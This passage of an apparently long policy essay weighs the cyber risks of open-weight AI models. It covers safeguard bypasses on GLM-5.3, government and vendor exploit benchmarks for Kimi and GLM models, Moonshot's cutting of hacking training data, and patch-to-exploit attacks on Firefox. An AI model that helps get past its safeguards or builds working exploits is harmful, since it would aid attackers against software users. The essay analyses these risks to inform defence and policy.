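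Some attackers won't need to modify the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around the model's safeguards with simple techniques 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, and has accused it of copying, so their comparison deserves some caution. But government testers found much the same weakness in another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

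Some users of open-weight models can still be suspended because they rent the hardware they need. Jyn estimates that a machine able to run GLM-5.3-flash costs $5,000 to $15,000, which a criminal business could afford. But Moonshot AI's newest model is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, so most people who want to use it will probably rent servers or pay a hosting company to run it. The company they pay can close their accounts, even though Moonshot can't.

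Governments can try to restrict future releases. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. Neither measure would remove copies people already have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several researchers have tried to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open models' scores on a combined index and found when a publicly available closed model first reached them. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index of overall ability. Mozilla compared the length of tasks models can complete. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't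 see in advance.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open model, December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Average since January 2026 | about 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks, spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks, spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

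The best open model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot published it on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. The lag is longer on private benchmarks, which may mean that open developers tune their models to well-known tests. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

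A general score can hide a larger gap in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in July 2026. That month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The test gives partial credit for each step toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). It never reached the last step, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of 32 stages, against 28.5 for the best American models.

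The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure the models' ability, not what a criminal could get from the public versions. If a stronger model refuses his requests, he may get more use out of a weaker one that complies.

The gap then narrowed quickly. In August, Zhipu published GLM-5.3, an open model. In Anthropic's tests on the same set of browser flaws, it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410. Anthropic had announced that model less than five months earlier, in April, and considered it too dangerous for general release.

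### What a few months are worth

Defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing's participants used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a discovered flaw remains a risk until the software's maker has written a fix and customers have installed it.

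Suppose a closed model can first find a software flaw on day 0, and an open-weight model can first find it on day 120. Defenders find it on day 0, the software maker takes 45 days to fix it, and customers take another 60 to install the update. They are protected by day 105, 15 days before attackers can find the flaw with the open model. If the open model lags by only 64 days, attackers have 41 days in which some customers are still exposed. If the lag is 120 days but defenders don't find the flaw until day 60, attackers have 45 days.

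Publishing a software fix can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One attack could steal files from anyone who visited a particular web page. An attacker who can read the fix doesn't need a model good enough to discover the flaw, so faster updates may protect users more than a slightly longer lag between closed and open-weight models would.

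It is uncertain how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release, and that an open Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October made him reconsider. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous and says "fine" may have been the wrong word. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step, since the Firefox attacker must still get people to visit the page.

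Lambert is right to separate predictions from observed damage. The October disclosures don't settle the argument, because a disclosure is a report of a flaw, not of a successful attack, and defenders may have found many of the flaws. The disclosures also don't show whether attackers used open models. But a few weeks without a visible disaster is weak reassurance, since victims may not notice an intrusion for months.

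### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can still limit an open model before publishing it, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by November 4. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what Moonshot did about hacking.

During training, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both from the public version's training and kept ordinary coding tasks.

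Moonshot then measured the difference with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice despite the program's defenses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the results for two other open models.

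| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. They doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker often needs to exploit only one flaw. With two flaws to try, and independent chances on each, the model would exploit at least one 96 percent of the time with the cuts and 99 percent without them.

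Moonshot still deserves some credit. It published a comparison with and without the cuts, which is unusual, and removing the training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. Someone who strips out the refusals would have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data and skill. But only Moonshot has run this test, so the exact figures need an independent check now that the weights are public.

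The weakest part is the standard Moonshot chose. Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As closed models improve, this standard lets open ones become more dangerous too. It also treats open and closed models as equally available to attackers, although the developer of a closed model can refuse a request and suspend the person who made it.

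A stricter rule would have had the same problem as a ban. DeepSeek's open model scores higher on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could download DeepSeek's instead. Moonshot would have given up a selling point for little public benefit unless DeepSeek, Zhipu and others made similar cuts. None of these companies belongs to the Forum, where they might otherwise discuss such a standard.

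### Refusing users and refusing messages

Spammers moved to new providers too, and spam volume recovered about four months after the hosting company McColo went offline. But they still had to deliver their messages to the same inboxes, and Gmail could refuse those messages wherever they came from and whatever software had written them. An AI developer can refuse only its own users. It can't see the requests that someone makes to another model or the messages that person then sends to victims.

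Companies that an abuser must go through to reach a victim or collect money are in the same position as a mail receiver. The table gives examples of what a developer might usefully tell them.

| Company | What it can refuse | Useful information from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Social platform | A post or an account | Accounts that a banned user was writing for |
| Bank or payment company | A transfer or an account | Account numbers in fraudulent invoices |
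| Telephone network | A call or text message | Numbers that a scam script tells victims to call |
| Hosting company | A website or rented server | Domains and servers in an attack plan |

The fraudster who asked a chatbot for forty overdue-invoice reminders had to tell his victims where to send the money. If the developer passes the account number to the bank, the bank can check whether the account is new and receives payments from strangers. Even if he writes his next invoices with an open model, the bank can stop the payments as long as he keeps the same account. But he may find an ordinary bank account easier to replace than spammers found their merchant accounts.

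Meta's tip to Cash App through Lantern was a warning of this kind. The Forum has no banks or telephone networks as members, so a developer would need another channel to reach them. Privacy law would still apply, but a developer could more easily justify sending one account number than a whole conversation.

Such warnings also have limits. Developers know nothing about people who have used only open models, so banks and platforms would still need to find most of them on their own. Some abuse also never reaches another company that could recognize it. If an offender makes abuse images on his own computer and never shares them, platforms have nothing to match, and a hacker who connects directly to a company's server may face only that company's defenses.

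### Open models in defense

Defenders can download open models too. On July 27, 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Cisco, Cloudflare, Hugging Face, IBM, Salesforce and other companies to build and share open security tools. The alliance wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Converge Digest reports that the alliance accepts that people can misuse both open and closed models, but argues that outside inspection and quick repairs strengthen defense.

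Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence that open models help defenders. A company under attack can't always wait for a developer to decide whether its questions are legitimate. With an open model, it can analyze the intrusion on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Moonshot adds that open models let more organizations check old software that seldom gets a security review. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize Zhipu's release, also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

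But the episode doesn't justify publishing every model. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face even though it failed every task in one of Anthropic's tests of how well models build attacks, so a model can be useful to defenders without being especially good at breaking in. Developers of closed models can also lift restrictions for people they have checked, as OpenAI does through Daybreak. That works for a security firm that applies in advance, but less well for a small company that discovers it needs help during an attack.

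Companies on both sides of the argument have commercial interests in it. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But Google and OpenAI, whose models are mostly closed, signed an industry letter in July backing open-weight AI. Axios reported that Anthropic had not signed it.

The Alliance's first contributions are tools, not reports about abusers. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes a framework for testing and tracing what AI agents do, and SiliconANGLE (2026) lists a Microsoft system that directs several agents to look for exploitable bugs. Such tools could help hosting companies and banks, including those too small to get early access to a closed model, find weaknesses in their own systems.
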